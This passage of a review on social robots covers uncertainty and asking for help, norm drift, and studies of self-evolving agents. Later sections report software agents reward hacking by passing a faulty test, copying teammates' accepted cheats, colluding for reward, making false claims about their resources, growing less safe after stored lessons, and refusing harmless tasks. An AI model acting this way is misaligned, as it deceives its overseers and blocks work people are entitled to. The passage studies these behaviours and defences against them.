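**Self-consistency** takes a vote. If K is the number of readings and n the number that support the most popular answer, the uncertainty is

u = 1 − n / K

With two possible answers, u is 0 for a 5–0 vote, 0.2 for a 4–1 vote and 0.4 for a 3–2 vote. If u is above a threshold, the robot keeps probing. The final account includes a behavior only if at least four of the five readings mention it.

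Five answers give only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty. A model equally likely to give either answer would still produce a 4–1 or 5–0 vote 37.5% of the time, and the robot would then detect little or no uncertainty.

In the **self-critique** step, one prompt has the model list every contradiction among the five readings. Another has it return to the video, mark each claim as supported, refuted or inconclusive, and check brief cues that only one reading mentioned. The robot keeps probing only if a contradiction survives this check or an important claim remains inconclusive.

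### Why settling a disagreement can hide a warning

The table shows the results for 108 clips in which a head turn had triggered the model.

| Result | Self-consistency | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the behavior | 65 (60%) | 65 (60%) |
| Correct action | 80 (74%) | 79 (73%) |
| Clips flagged as doubtful | 22 | 11 |
| Flagged clips where probing was right | 10 | 5 |
| Invented behaviors in the final accounts | 1 | 5 |

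Self-critique raised half as many doubts as self-consistency but chose the right action no more often. It made fewer unnecessary pauses (6 versus 12) but more mistakes without a warning (23 versus 16). Some of those mistakes may have been missed invitations, which would not have bothered anyone, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the check adds little new evidence. Suppose three readings report that a woman glanced at the robot and two report that she didn't. The same model then processes the same video again. If the glance was too brief or blurred for the model to detect reliably, the check is just a sixth reading. But its result replaces the 3–2 split with a definite statement, so the model that chooses the action gets no information about the disagreement.

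Checking cues that only one reading detected has a similar drawback, because self-critique may keep an invented glance that the vote would discard. This may explain the five invented behaviors. But self-critique may also recover real glances that the vote loses. Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of detecting a real but brief glance. At least one of the five readings will detect it 92% of the time, but four or more will do so only 9% of the time, so the vote loses most of these glances.

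A developer could keep the benefits of both by using the video check to improve the account and the original vote to help decide whether to act, wait or ask. A 3–2 split would then still be a reason for caution, even after the check had resolved it.

These results come from the judgment of one expert, who had also helped annotate the data. The 108 clips came from only 30 encounters, so many of them show the same people and situations. The test also didn't include a simple comparison, such as a robot that always keeps probing. Most importantly, the people in the recordings were reacting to the human operator's driving, and nobody has shown in a live trial how people would respond to the pipeline's choices.

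### Waiting without bothering anyone

Waiting works in the café partly because, as Bu and colleagues noticed, someone whose first dismissive look had no effect would often give a second, clearer one. But their robot waited by continuing to probe, which a person who has already looked away may find intrusive.

It would be safer for the robot to stop outside the person's personal space, turn slightly aside and watch for a few more seconds. If nothing happens, it should leave. This does little harm whether or not the person wanted the robot.

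The robot should also remember what it saw while waiting. The café pipeline judges each clip separately, so it can't combine two weak signs of refusal into stronger evidence. Suppose uninterested people are twice as likely to look away as interested ones. If the person looks away once, the chance that they are uninterested rises from 50% to 67%. If they look away again, and the second time is independent of the first, it rises to 80%.

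### Asking when more than one option remains

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*, is the best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here," and gives each a probability. The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable probabilities into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one:

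1. Collect N example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. Give each example the score 1 − f, where f is the probability the model gave to the correct option.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

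Suppose a developer has nine examples and accepts an error rate of 20%. The model gave the correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each example's score is 1 minus that probability. The eighth-lowest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. If it then rates approaching at 0.55, waiting at 0.35 and leaving at 0.10, two options remain and it asks. If it rates approaching at 0.80, only that option remains and it approaches.

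If the target is 80%, KnowNo's set of options will contain the correct one at least 80% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated, provided that new situations resemble the examples. The robot asks for help more often when the model is worse. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, KnowNo asked in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5. When a robot arm sorted food over several steps, it completed 74% of trials with help, compared with 38% without. It asked at least once in 92% of the trials where help was available.

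### From objects to people

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that reduces unnecessary questions by having the robot ask only when a person's possible intentions call for different actions. For example, if someone may want either vegetables or produce sorted and both go in the same bin, the robot doesn't need to ask which. The method also lets a developer limit how often the robot asks, although there may be no setting that meets both a strict limit and a high success target.

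In a simulation where a robot and a human-driven vehicle had to avoid meeting in a narrow hallway, the robot asked in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, with almost the same success rate. In a simulated home, where the robot had to stay at least a meter from a person, it asked in 0% of runs and succeeded in 86%, while KnowNo again asked in 58%. A version that could never ask succeeded in only 61%, a gap that needs explaining because the full method also asked in 0% of runs. With real robot arms sorting objects, the method still asked in 85% to 87% of plans.

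*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes the system closest to a self-critique loop. A VLM critic reads descriptions of what several possible movements would lead to, plus the option "none of the above." Conformal prediction then narrows the list. If only one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movement.

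Without calibration, the critic was overconfident when instructions were ambiguous. Having it reason step by step before giving probabilities caused the opposite problem, with the robot asking for clarification nearly every time. A better method was to have it list what the person might want, estimate how likely each intention was, and rate the movements separately for each:

P(movement) = Σ P(movement | intention) × P(intention)

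With this method and clarifying questions, the success rate on ambiguous instructions was 15 percentage points higher than with the uncalibrated critic, or about three more successes in 20 trials. The tasks were placing cups, blocks and nuts, but the same formula would suit a café robot, whose critic could separately consider whether a person wants to throw something away, hasn't noticed the robot or is ignoring it.

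Work on people has mostly applied conformal prediction to where they will move. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), for instance, predicts regions that should contain a person's joints over the next moments. No study appears to have used the method to decide whether someone would welcome a robot or find it rude, and doing so would raise several problems:

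- **People react to the robot.** *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how people move, which breaks a guarantee based on old recordings. Its remedy is to simulate people's reactions to each plan and recalculate.
- **The guarantee is an average.** If one café visitor in ten refuses by quietly looking down, the robot could misread every one of them and still meet a target of 85%.
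- **The correct answer may be disputed.** Someone has to label the examples, and Bu and colleagues' experts had different styles. Some kept approaching until no space remained, while others held back.
- **Coverage isn't the same as a good decision.** Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between such guarantees and what a decision-maker wants is unclear. A set containing "approach" and "leave" counts as a success even though it tells the robot very little.

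A developer could still try this with the café recordings by treating "keep probing" as the correct answer for ambiguous clips. Using one clip per encounter would avoid counting the same person several times.

Telling a model to ask when unsure is unlikely to be enough. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that agents answering questions about their surroundings failed to recognize when a question was ambiguous, and that larger models, better prompts and extra training brought only superficial gains. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) introduces a similar test for robots that turn instructions into actions.

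### The cost of asking too often

A robot that asks about everything makes few mistakes but leaves people with much of the work. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, had a simulated robot help simulated people at home over several days, and scored it with

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

Versions trained to decide when to ask were highly accurate and asked relatively few questions. One that relied on examples in its prompt was also accurate but asked the most questions.

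The formula penalizes questions heavily, though. A robot that is right 70% of the time without asking scores 0.70. If it asked one question every two steps, it would need 105% accuracy to match that, so asking that often would always lower its score. The formula also applies the same penalty to every question, whether the person is idle or carrying hot soup.

The timing of a robot's requests for help can matter as much as their number. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots using 33,079 transport requests from a German hospital. The robots needed staff to load, unload and clean them. Under a rule designed to reduce delays, 46% of robot missions began when every transporter was busy, compared with 18% when the same number of missions began at random. Sending robots only when someone was free to help halved the calls to staff and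 reduced delays, mostly because fewer robots went out. Human transport alone still had the shortest average delay. The simulation used assumed task times and did not measure how staff felt about the interruptions.

The wording of a request and the choice of helper matter too. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), 178 people acted on help requests written by others. Experts succeeded in 76% of trials and novices in 48%, and both groups reported less workload when they found a request clearer. This is only a correlation, and easier problems may also be easier to describe. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) measured how types of question, from multiple choice to open-ended explanations, affect workload, so that a feeding robot could consider the workload before asking.

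In the café, even a short question such as "Do you have any trash?" interrupts a conversation and makes someone answer. The robot could ask less intrusively by stopping a few steps away with its opening facing the table. Anyone with trash could then wave it over, and everyone else could keep eating.

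## How learned norms drift

Norm drift happens when a robot's learned norms gradually move away from what the people around it accept. A robot that asks people what they want can store their answers for the next encounter. It may also store its own conclusions about how an encounter went, some of which will be wrong.

### What a robot stores

A robot can carry several kinds of information from one encounter to the next, and some are much easier to correct than others:

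| What it stores | Example | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Stand 1.2 meters from visitors | Edit or delete the rule |
| Summaries | This resident likes quiet mornings | Rewrite the summary from the original records, if they still exist |
| Past cases | A successful delivery, which the robot looks up in similar situations | Delete the case and any lessons drawn from it |
| Model weights | A controller retrained on last month's encounters | Restore an older version and lose everything learned since |

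*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* places robots that handle objects among the agents that can run the fewest trials and get the least reliable feedback. Social robots probably have the same problem, so they may take a long time to correct a wrong lesson.

Suppose a robot greets Mr. Olsen, a care-home resident, while his hearing aid is off. He doesn't answer, and the robot stores the lesson that he prefers not to be greeted. The next morning it passes him in silence. He doesn't object, so the robot counts the encounter as a success. After a few more mornings, it condenses its notes into a rule that residents on his corridor like to be left alone.

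The robot's rule against greeting Mr. Olsen now seems to rest on several encounters, but only the first contained any evidence, and the robot misread it. The later encounters couldn't correct the mistake because the robot never greeted him again. If the critic uses the same memory, it will probably approve of the silence too.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes this as a change in authority. An observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, and eventually a standing procedure, without anyone deciding that it should. The survey recommends separating permission to store something from permission to act on it. For example, the robot could note that Mr. Olsen didn't answer, but keep greeting him until it had asked him or seen him react several times. Before turning a lesson into a general rule, the robot should also check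 for evidence against the lesson and record which encounters it came from.

### How SONAR learns a distance

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system that lets a robot adjust its social norms over time. The system ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Many of its norms are if-then rules with vague terms, such as "if the situation is sociable, keep a medium distance." Fuzzy logic gives these terms numerical meanings. Each term applies fully within a core range of values and less and less outside it. For example, a distance of 2 meters might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2.

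SONAR learns by changing what the terms mean:

1. The robot records distances and other measurements during encounters. It labels each situation with the interpretation that fits best, such as sociable or related to duty.
2. Once it has enough measurements for one interpretation, it finds the rules that mention that interpretation.
3. It stretches the range of possible distances if any new measurement falls outside it.
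4. It moves the core of "medium" towards the average of the new measurements.
5. It adjusts the width of the core towards their standard deviation.

Suppose the core of "medium" runs from 1.1 to 1.3 meters and its edges reach 0.6 and 2.0 meters. The robot then collects a batch of distances with an average of 0.9 meters and a standard deviation of 0.2. The core moves to 0.8–1.0 meters and keeps its width. (The printed formula for this step subtracts the two ends of the core where it should add them to find the center, so anyone rebuilding SONAR would need to correct it.)

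Whether this change is an improvement depends on who chose the distances. If the robot watched two people talking, the average reflects what they found comfortable. If it measured its own distance from people, the average partly reflects where it chose to stop. A robot that stops too close will then collect evidence that standing close is normal.

The labels in step 1 can make this worse, because the rules that produce them may use the same terms, and SONAR updates the terms there too. A new meaning for "medium" can then change which encounters the robot counts as sociable, and therefore which measurements it learns from next.

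SONAR limits what can drift. It doesn't create new rules, and learning doesn't change its obligations or prohibitions, such as the rule against raising a topic before greeting someone. The robot may still learn to stand too close.

In experiments with the Nao robot, people enjoyed conversations more and trusted the robot more when it used SONAR than when it used a version without explicit social rules. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested the learning separately, in computer simulations of different societies, where SONAR found suitable behavior from a fairly small amount of data. The experiments with people therefore support using explicit norms but don't show how those norms would change over months of interaction with real people.

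### Twenty small steps closer

A robot that treats silence as approval can drift even if each change is tiny. Suppose it starts 1.2 meters from people and stands 2% closer after every encounter without a complaint. After n such encounters, its distance is

dₙ = 1.2 × 0.98ⁿ

The first change is only 2.4 centimeters, which few people would notice. After 20 changes, the distance is 0.80 meters. After 49, it is below 0.45 meters, the discomfort distance *NaviSTAR* used for navigation.

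Complaints slow this down but may not stop it soon enough. Suppose the robot moves back 10% after each complaint, and people complain more as it gets closer. Its distance will settle around the point where the two kinds of change cancel out. If p is the share of encounters that produce a complaint, then

(1 − p) × ln 0.98 + p × ln 1.10 = 0

This gives p = 0.17, so the robot keeps moving closer on average until about 17% of encounters produce a complaint. If only a quarter of uncomfortable people complain, about 70% of people will be uncomfortable by then. The robot may therefore settle much closer than people like.

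When people avoid the robot, its evidence becomes even more biased. Suppose 100 people regularly meet it, 30 are uncomfortable, and a quarter of those complain each time. The complaint rate is 7.5%. If half of the uncomfortable people start using another corridor, the robot meets 85 people, of whom 15 are uncomfortable, and the complaint rate falls to 4.4% even though nobody has become more comfortable with the robot.

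It would be safer to treat silence as missing evidence. The robot could move closer only when people do something informative, such as stepping towards it to talk. A developer could also compare how many people use the corridor with and without the robot there, which might reveal avoidance that the robot can't observe from its own encounters.

### Telling drift from adaptation

A robot that moves from 1.2 to 0.8 meters may be learning what a household wants or drifting away from it. The size of the change doesn't distinguish the two. A developer needs to know what people prefer now, and how far the robot's behavior is from that with and without learning:

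Effect of learning = gap for the learning robot − gap for a copy that never learned

A negative result means that learning brought the robot closer to people's preferences. In this invented example, the learning robot stands at 0.8 meters and the original copy at 1.2 meters:

| What people prefer now | Gap without learning | Gap with learning | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 0 m | −0.4 m, proper adaptation |
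| 1.2 m | 0 m | 0.4 m | +0.4 m, drift |
| 1.6 m, after a flu outbreak | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | +0.4 m, drift |

In the last row, the original robot is also wrong, because people's norm has changed and the robot's has not. Freezing a robot's norms prevents them from drifting but can leave them out of date.

*SEABench* (2026) uses a similar comparison for software agents. An agent first completes tasks and can revise its own memory, tools and control files as it works. The researchers then switch off learning and test the agent's safety. They attribute a failure to learning only if the agent's updates contributed to it and a copy that had not learned avoids it.

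Finding out what people prefer is the hard part for a social robot. The developer should ask everyone who shares the space, including those who avoid the robot, and do so privately, since people may be polite in front of it. The developer could repeat the surveys that Malle and colleagues used to collect norms every few months. The robot could also keep its original distance from people in a random sample of encounters, to let the developer compare their reactions to the original and current distances.

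Averages can hide disagreements within a household. If one person wants the robot to stand 0.7 meters away and another wants 1.3, a robot that always stands 1.0 meters away suits neither. Recording each person's preferences separately avoids this. It also guards against a household teaching the robot to treat one member badly, which could look like successful adaptation if the developer counted only the majority's answers.

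### Software agents that learn from their own successes

The next few studies tested software agents, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete harmless tasks, save short lessons from them and look up relevant lessons in later tasks. The models' weights stayed the same. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions.

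In the longest run, a web agent based on Qwen3-32B completed more than 800 steps. Its rate of unsafe behavior rose slightly, from about 52% before it learned anything to over 55%, and never returned to its starting level.

The results from simulated household tasks are stronger and closer to robotics. After learning from harmless chores, all seven models became less safe, and their rates of unsafe behavior rose by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 30.1% to 39.0%. One of the harmful instructions was to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The test measured physical hazards, so it doesn't show whether the agents would also become ruder.

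Longer prompts don't explain most of the effect. In one comparison, GPT-4o's unsafe rate on the household tasks was 21.2% before learning and 27.9% with the stored lessons. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 23.4%.

The likely cause is that the lessons described how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. A delivery robot could develop the same bias if it stored only its successful trips, because it would have many examples of getting through a crowd and few of waiting for people to finish talking. Saving examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused more harmless tasks. A robot that stored every occasion when it should have held back might similarly become too hesitant.

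*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) found that easy tasks can teach an agent to drop a useful habit. Small models could solve math problems by reasoning alone or by using a coding tool, which cost more. The researchers gave the models several rounds of easy problems, which rarely required the tool, and then tested them on hard ones.

One version of Qwen3-4B was trained to use the tool. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without this training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the trained model lost its advantage. A robot could similarly stop knocking if most of the rooms it enters are empty, because knocking takes time and usually makes no difference.

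### Software agents that learn from one another

Robots that share a memory could also pick up one another's mistakes. Han and colleagues tested this with groups of eight agents that could collude for a larger reward if enough of them joined in. Collusion tended to rise over three rounds when it required two or four agents, but when it required six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from trying. The first few results therefore strongly influenced what the group later treated as normal.

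Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had persistent memories, could vote on laws, and had instructions not to steal, fight or burn buildings. Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke these rules:

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
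|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift," but the largest change was towards better behavior. The increase for Claude came from three violations in 8,168 actions. The comparison is also between different towns, so it doesn't directly show any agent's norms changing over time. Grok's own town died out within four days, so its rate is hard to compare with that of a town that lasted longer.

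The figures come from one representative run per town, and individual agents differed greatly. In the mixed town, one Gemini agent broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%. Counting broken rules also missed other bad behavior. The all-Claude town had no thefts or violence, but its agents made 18 confirmed false claims about their resources, mostly that they had run out of credits. A developer who tracks only a robot's measurable rules, such as distance, could likewise miss drift in its honesty or tone.

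*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on how cheating spreads among agents, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. When agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

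Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Self-critique loops could have the same problem because they often show the actor its earlier attempts along with the criticisms, and the actor might copy a rejected behavior from that history. However, honest work always failed the faulty test in these experiments, which made cheating unusually tempting.

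What an agent carried forward strongly affected whether it cheated. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Short notes may therefore spread less bad behavior than full records, but they could also lose useful lessons.

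Warnings helped most when they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never copied one.

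### How common drift is

These experiments show that drift can happen without anyone tampering with an agent's memory. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled tests with agents instructed to stay within their authorization. A change that improves performance can also introduce a failure, and the process that selects which version to keep may then preserve the failure.

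Chen and colleagues find that no one has yet established how often norms drift in ordinary use, without an attacker. The experiments can't provide an estimate, because their designers created conditions in which drift was easy to observe. Han and colleagues rewarded the shortcut, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Estimating the frequency for robots would require following many of them through normal work and comparing each with a copy that didn't learn.

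### Keeping versions and undoing changes

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong lesson by storing every norm with its earlier versions, the encounters it came from and the people it applies to. If a robot stops greeting Mr. Olsen and his daughter explains that he likes being greeted, the developer can restore the old behavior.

Deleting the original lesson leaves in place the rule about his whole corridor, which the robot derived from it. Chen and colleagues point out that blocking a bad action is much easier than repairing its cause, since a repair has to fix everything derived from the faulty memory. They found little evidence on how well such repairs work. After a rollback, the developer should let the robot resume learning, then test the same situation again in case another stored summary brings the mistake back.

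Retrained weights are harder to repair than readable rules because a developer usually can't remove a single lesson from them. Keeping social norms in readable rules and using retraining mainly for physical skills would make rollback more practical. Rollback still can't undo the effect on people, who may have decided weeks earlier that the robot is unfriendly.

### A judge that does not learn

Another safeguard is a critic whose standards don't change as the robot learns. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a separate supervisor model to coding and math agents that train on tasks they create themselves. The supervisor reviewed the agents' tasks, reasoning and results, and its comments went into their prompts for the next round.

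The table shows how well three models resisted reward hacking, as percentages:

| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 46.3 |

The supervisor helped every time, but two of the three models still ended below their starting level. Fixed written instructions helped the largest of these models less, raising its score only to 43.9%, so the supervisor's comments added something that general rules did not.

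Comments on whether the work had succeeded were the most useful, and more frequent reviews brought diminishing gains. A robot's supervisor might therefore need to review only a sample of encounters, but without test results it would have to rely on people's own reports.

A fixed judge will also penalize proper adaptation. If a household prefers a distance of 0.8 meters, a judge set to 1.2 will keep marking the robot down. The judge would be more useful if it flagged the change and let the household decide.

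### Asking people to approve changes

People can approve changes to a robot's norms before they take effect, but they need to see the total change. They are unlikely to object to a request to stand two centimeters closer, but 20 such approvals bring the robot 40 centimeters closer, to the same 0.8 meters it would reach without an approval step. Each request should show the original, current and proposed distances.

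If the robot asks for approval of every revision, people may start agreeing without reading the requests. It could instead make small changes within a fixed range and ask only before going outside it. Someone affected by the change should be the one to approve it. A building manager can decide which corridors the robot uses, but can't know how close each resident wants it to stand.

### Rules outside the learning system

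Ramnauth and colleagues' Grounded Observer framework, which developed from the observer that corrected Jibo's small talk, keeps the rules outside the model that produces the behavior. Developers can change a rule without retraining the model, and the model can't rewrite the rules as it learns.

The framework evaluates the course of an interaction as well as each reply. One piece of advice may be fine, but several in a row can turn small talk into a lecture. The observer can track repetition or growing frustration across turns, and it can reject a reply when its confidence in its assessment is low.

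Ramnauth and colleagues borrow the underlying idea from robot safety, where a controller permits only actions that keep the system within acceptable limits:

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is acceptable for every possible ξ}

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, ξ is whatever the robot can't predict, and f gives the situation that follows. If the robot must stay at least 1 meter from a person who might lean forward 0.2 meters, it has to stop at least 1.2 meters away. The framework can only approximate this for social behavior, because nobody can list everything a person might do.

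Such a rule will miss slow drift if it compares each distance only with the previous one, because all 20 of the small steps will pass. If it compares each distance with the original 1.2 meters and allows a difference of 0.12 meters, it will block the sixth step. But in a household that prefers 0.8 meters, this second version would keep the robot too far away until someone changed the rule.

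## How people respond to robots that adapt or correct themselves

Households differ in how close they want a robot to stand, so one fixed rule won't suit them all. People often show what they want without saying it, by stepping back, looking away, laughing or interrupting. A robot can use these reactions to revise its behavior. People then react to the revision, especially if the robot admits a mistake in front of them.

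### Learning from distance and laughter

Robots adapted to people's reactions long before they ran on language models. In 2008, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues proposed a robot that read small body signals from the person it was facing. It used reinforcement learning to adjust its distance, eye contact, and the speed and timing of its movements. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of comedy systems, describes a Nao robot that performed stand-up around 2010 and chose each joke based on how the audience had reacted to the last one.

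Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, tried this with one listener at a time. Their robot could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make sounds or combine these. A webcam and a microphone estimated how much the person smiled and laughed from the punchline onwards, and the robot scored each act as follows:

reward = ½ × average smile + ½ × average laughter

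After trying every kind of act once, the robot mostly chose the kind with the highest expected reward. Twenty-four students watched 25 acts by this robot and 25 by a version that chose at random, and half of the students saw the two versions in the opposite order.

Over both sessions, the learning robot did not amuse people significantly more. The paper gives a p-value of .022 for this comparison, but the reported mean and standard error give about .22, so .022 is probably a misprint. In the first session alone, the 12 people who had the learning robot were more amused than the other 12 by 0.87 standard deviations. With groups this small, the true difference could be from almost nothing to 1.7 standard deviations.

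People who started with the learning robot stayed amused when it switched to random jokes, so first impressions seem to have carried over. The researchers measured amusement with the same score that the robot was learning to raise, so a higher score doesn't prove that people found the robot funnier. In questionnaires, people sometimes preferred the random version's faces, perhaps because it offered more variety.

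### How visible a mistake is in people's reactions

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm unsupervised in a university hallway for about three weeks. It sometimes made deliberate mistakes, such as brewing without a capsule. Forty-nine people used it in 39 interactions and saw 43 errors, all but one of which drew a visible or audible reaction.

| Reaction | Errors that drew it (%) | Interactions with it outside errors (%) |
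|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44 | 0 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because an interaction lasted over five minutes and a first reaction to an error lasted only about nine seconds. Smiles may therefore have been more frequent during errors than the table suggests. Still, a robot would often be wrong if it always read a smile as approval, or always as a sign of trouble. Grimaces and helping hands are better evidence of an error, though many errors prompted neither.

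Groups gave useful information, such as the cause, for 96% of the robot's errors, compared with 15% for people who were alone. Groups also talked far more about other things, so the robot would have to pick out the relevant remarks.

People give a robot less help when it says the wrong thing than when it drops a capsule. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) analyzed 240 conversations about recipes between 40 people and a Furhat robot. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported mistakes in about 700 of 2,600 exchanges.

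Computer-vision models that watched people's faces did barely better than chance at finding these exchanges. Human raters watching the videos caught only about half of the deliberate mistakes. People often noticed a mistake but didn't show it. Similarly, two people in the live test by Lockwood and colleagues found a conversation strange but didn't say so. People could report a mistake privately with the button, so they may have had less reason to frown.

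The two studies measured different things, since the coffee researchers knew when an error had happened and looked for a reaction, whereas Janssens and colleagues' raters had to infer the error from the reaction. Still, the difference in their results fits an earlier finding that Janssens and colleagues describe. A model that tracked people's head and shoulder movements was better at detecting a robot's technical failures than its violations of social norms. People's reactions may therefore be least useful for correcting a robot's manners, because it is often polite to hide those reactions.

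### Interruptions and spoken corrections

Interruptions are harder to miss. Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, built a robot that speaks with GPT-4o and uses GPT-4o-mini to work out why someone has cut in. It responds as follows:

- If the person agrees or supplies a word, the robot nods and carries on. It ignores a brief "yeah."
- If the person asks for clarification, it answers and then returns to what it was saying.
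- If the person disagrees or changes the subject, it normally gives way at once. But if it has been speaking for less than five seconds, it asks to finish, summarizes the rest and then gives way.
- If the person says "stop" or the robot's name, it always gives way immediately.

Twenty-one people discussed desert survival and capital punishment with the robot. Twice in each discussion, it talked for about a minute to provoke interruptions. The system successfully handled 104 of 111 interruptions. Everyone talked with the same version, so the study doesn't show how much better the system was than a robot that stops whenever someone speaks.

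The system decides who should speak next, but it doesn't evaluate whether the robot gave people a reason to interrupt. In one exchange, a participant cut off the robot's remark about stress to suggest using a pistol as a signal, and the robot replied, "Let me finish my thought." A social critic could have treated the interruption as evidence that the remark was unwelcome, and the robot could have dropped it.

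People can also tell a robot what they want changed. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), users corrected a robot's plans aloud, for example by asking it to pour less water. Users rated the plans produced from 24 requests, and found 4 only partly satisfying and 3 unsatisfactory. Some plans left out part of the request, and others included changes nobody had asked for. These were physical tasks, where users could see whether the robot had understood. A request about social behavior, such as "be less pushy", would leave more room for error.

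Using a language model also takes time. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compares a scripted robot with one that used a language model and followed people's gaze. People rated the language-model version higher on confidence (5.6 versus 4.4, d = 0.81). The two versions didn't differ significantly in usability, though, and some people complained of long delays.

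### Asking whether something went wrong

Lim and colleagues used a model as CRISP's critic partly because asking people for feedback during an interaction can make them less satisfied. The best evidence here from live interactions suggests that a short, well-timed question can make them more satisfied.

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, compared two versions of a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. One version corrected a mistake only when someone reported it. The other also watched for reactions:

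1. Software tracked the person's facial movements, and GPT-4 checked their speech for reactions such as surprise.
2. If more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction to an error, or the speech did, the system checked whether the robot had moved in the last three seconds.
3. If it had, the robot paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
4. If the person reported a problem, the robot apologized and fixed it. If not, the system became less sensitive for a while.

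Fourteen people used each version. The table shows the results for the assembly task, with average times and median ratings.

| Measure | Reports only | Reports and reactions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an error | 11.2 s | 9.0 s | d = 0.88 |
| Satisfaction with error handling (1–7) | 5.00 | 6.25 | r = 0.50 |
| Quality as a teammate (1–7) | 4.44 | 5.22 | r = 0.39 |

Both versions eventually detected every error in this task, so the improvement was in speed and how people felt. People even liked questions that came after a false alarm. One participant was uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake and was relieved when the robot detected the mistake itself.

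So people may have liked the robot for its questions rather than its detection. A third version that asked the same number of questions at random times would have tested this. In addition, the robot's errors were mistakes in the task, such as picking up the wrong pipe, rather than lapses in manners. A robot that has just interrupted someone might make things worse by stopping to ask whether everything is all right.

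### Admitting a mistake

Researchers use the term "trust repair" for a robot's attempts to win back confidence after a mistake. The usual methods are apologies, explanations, promises and fixing the problem.

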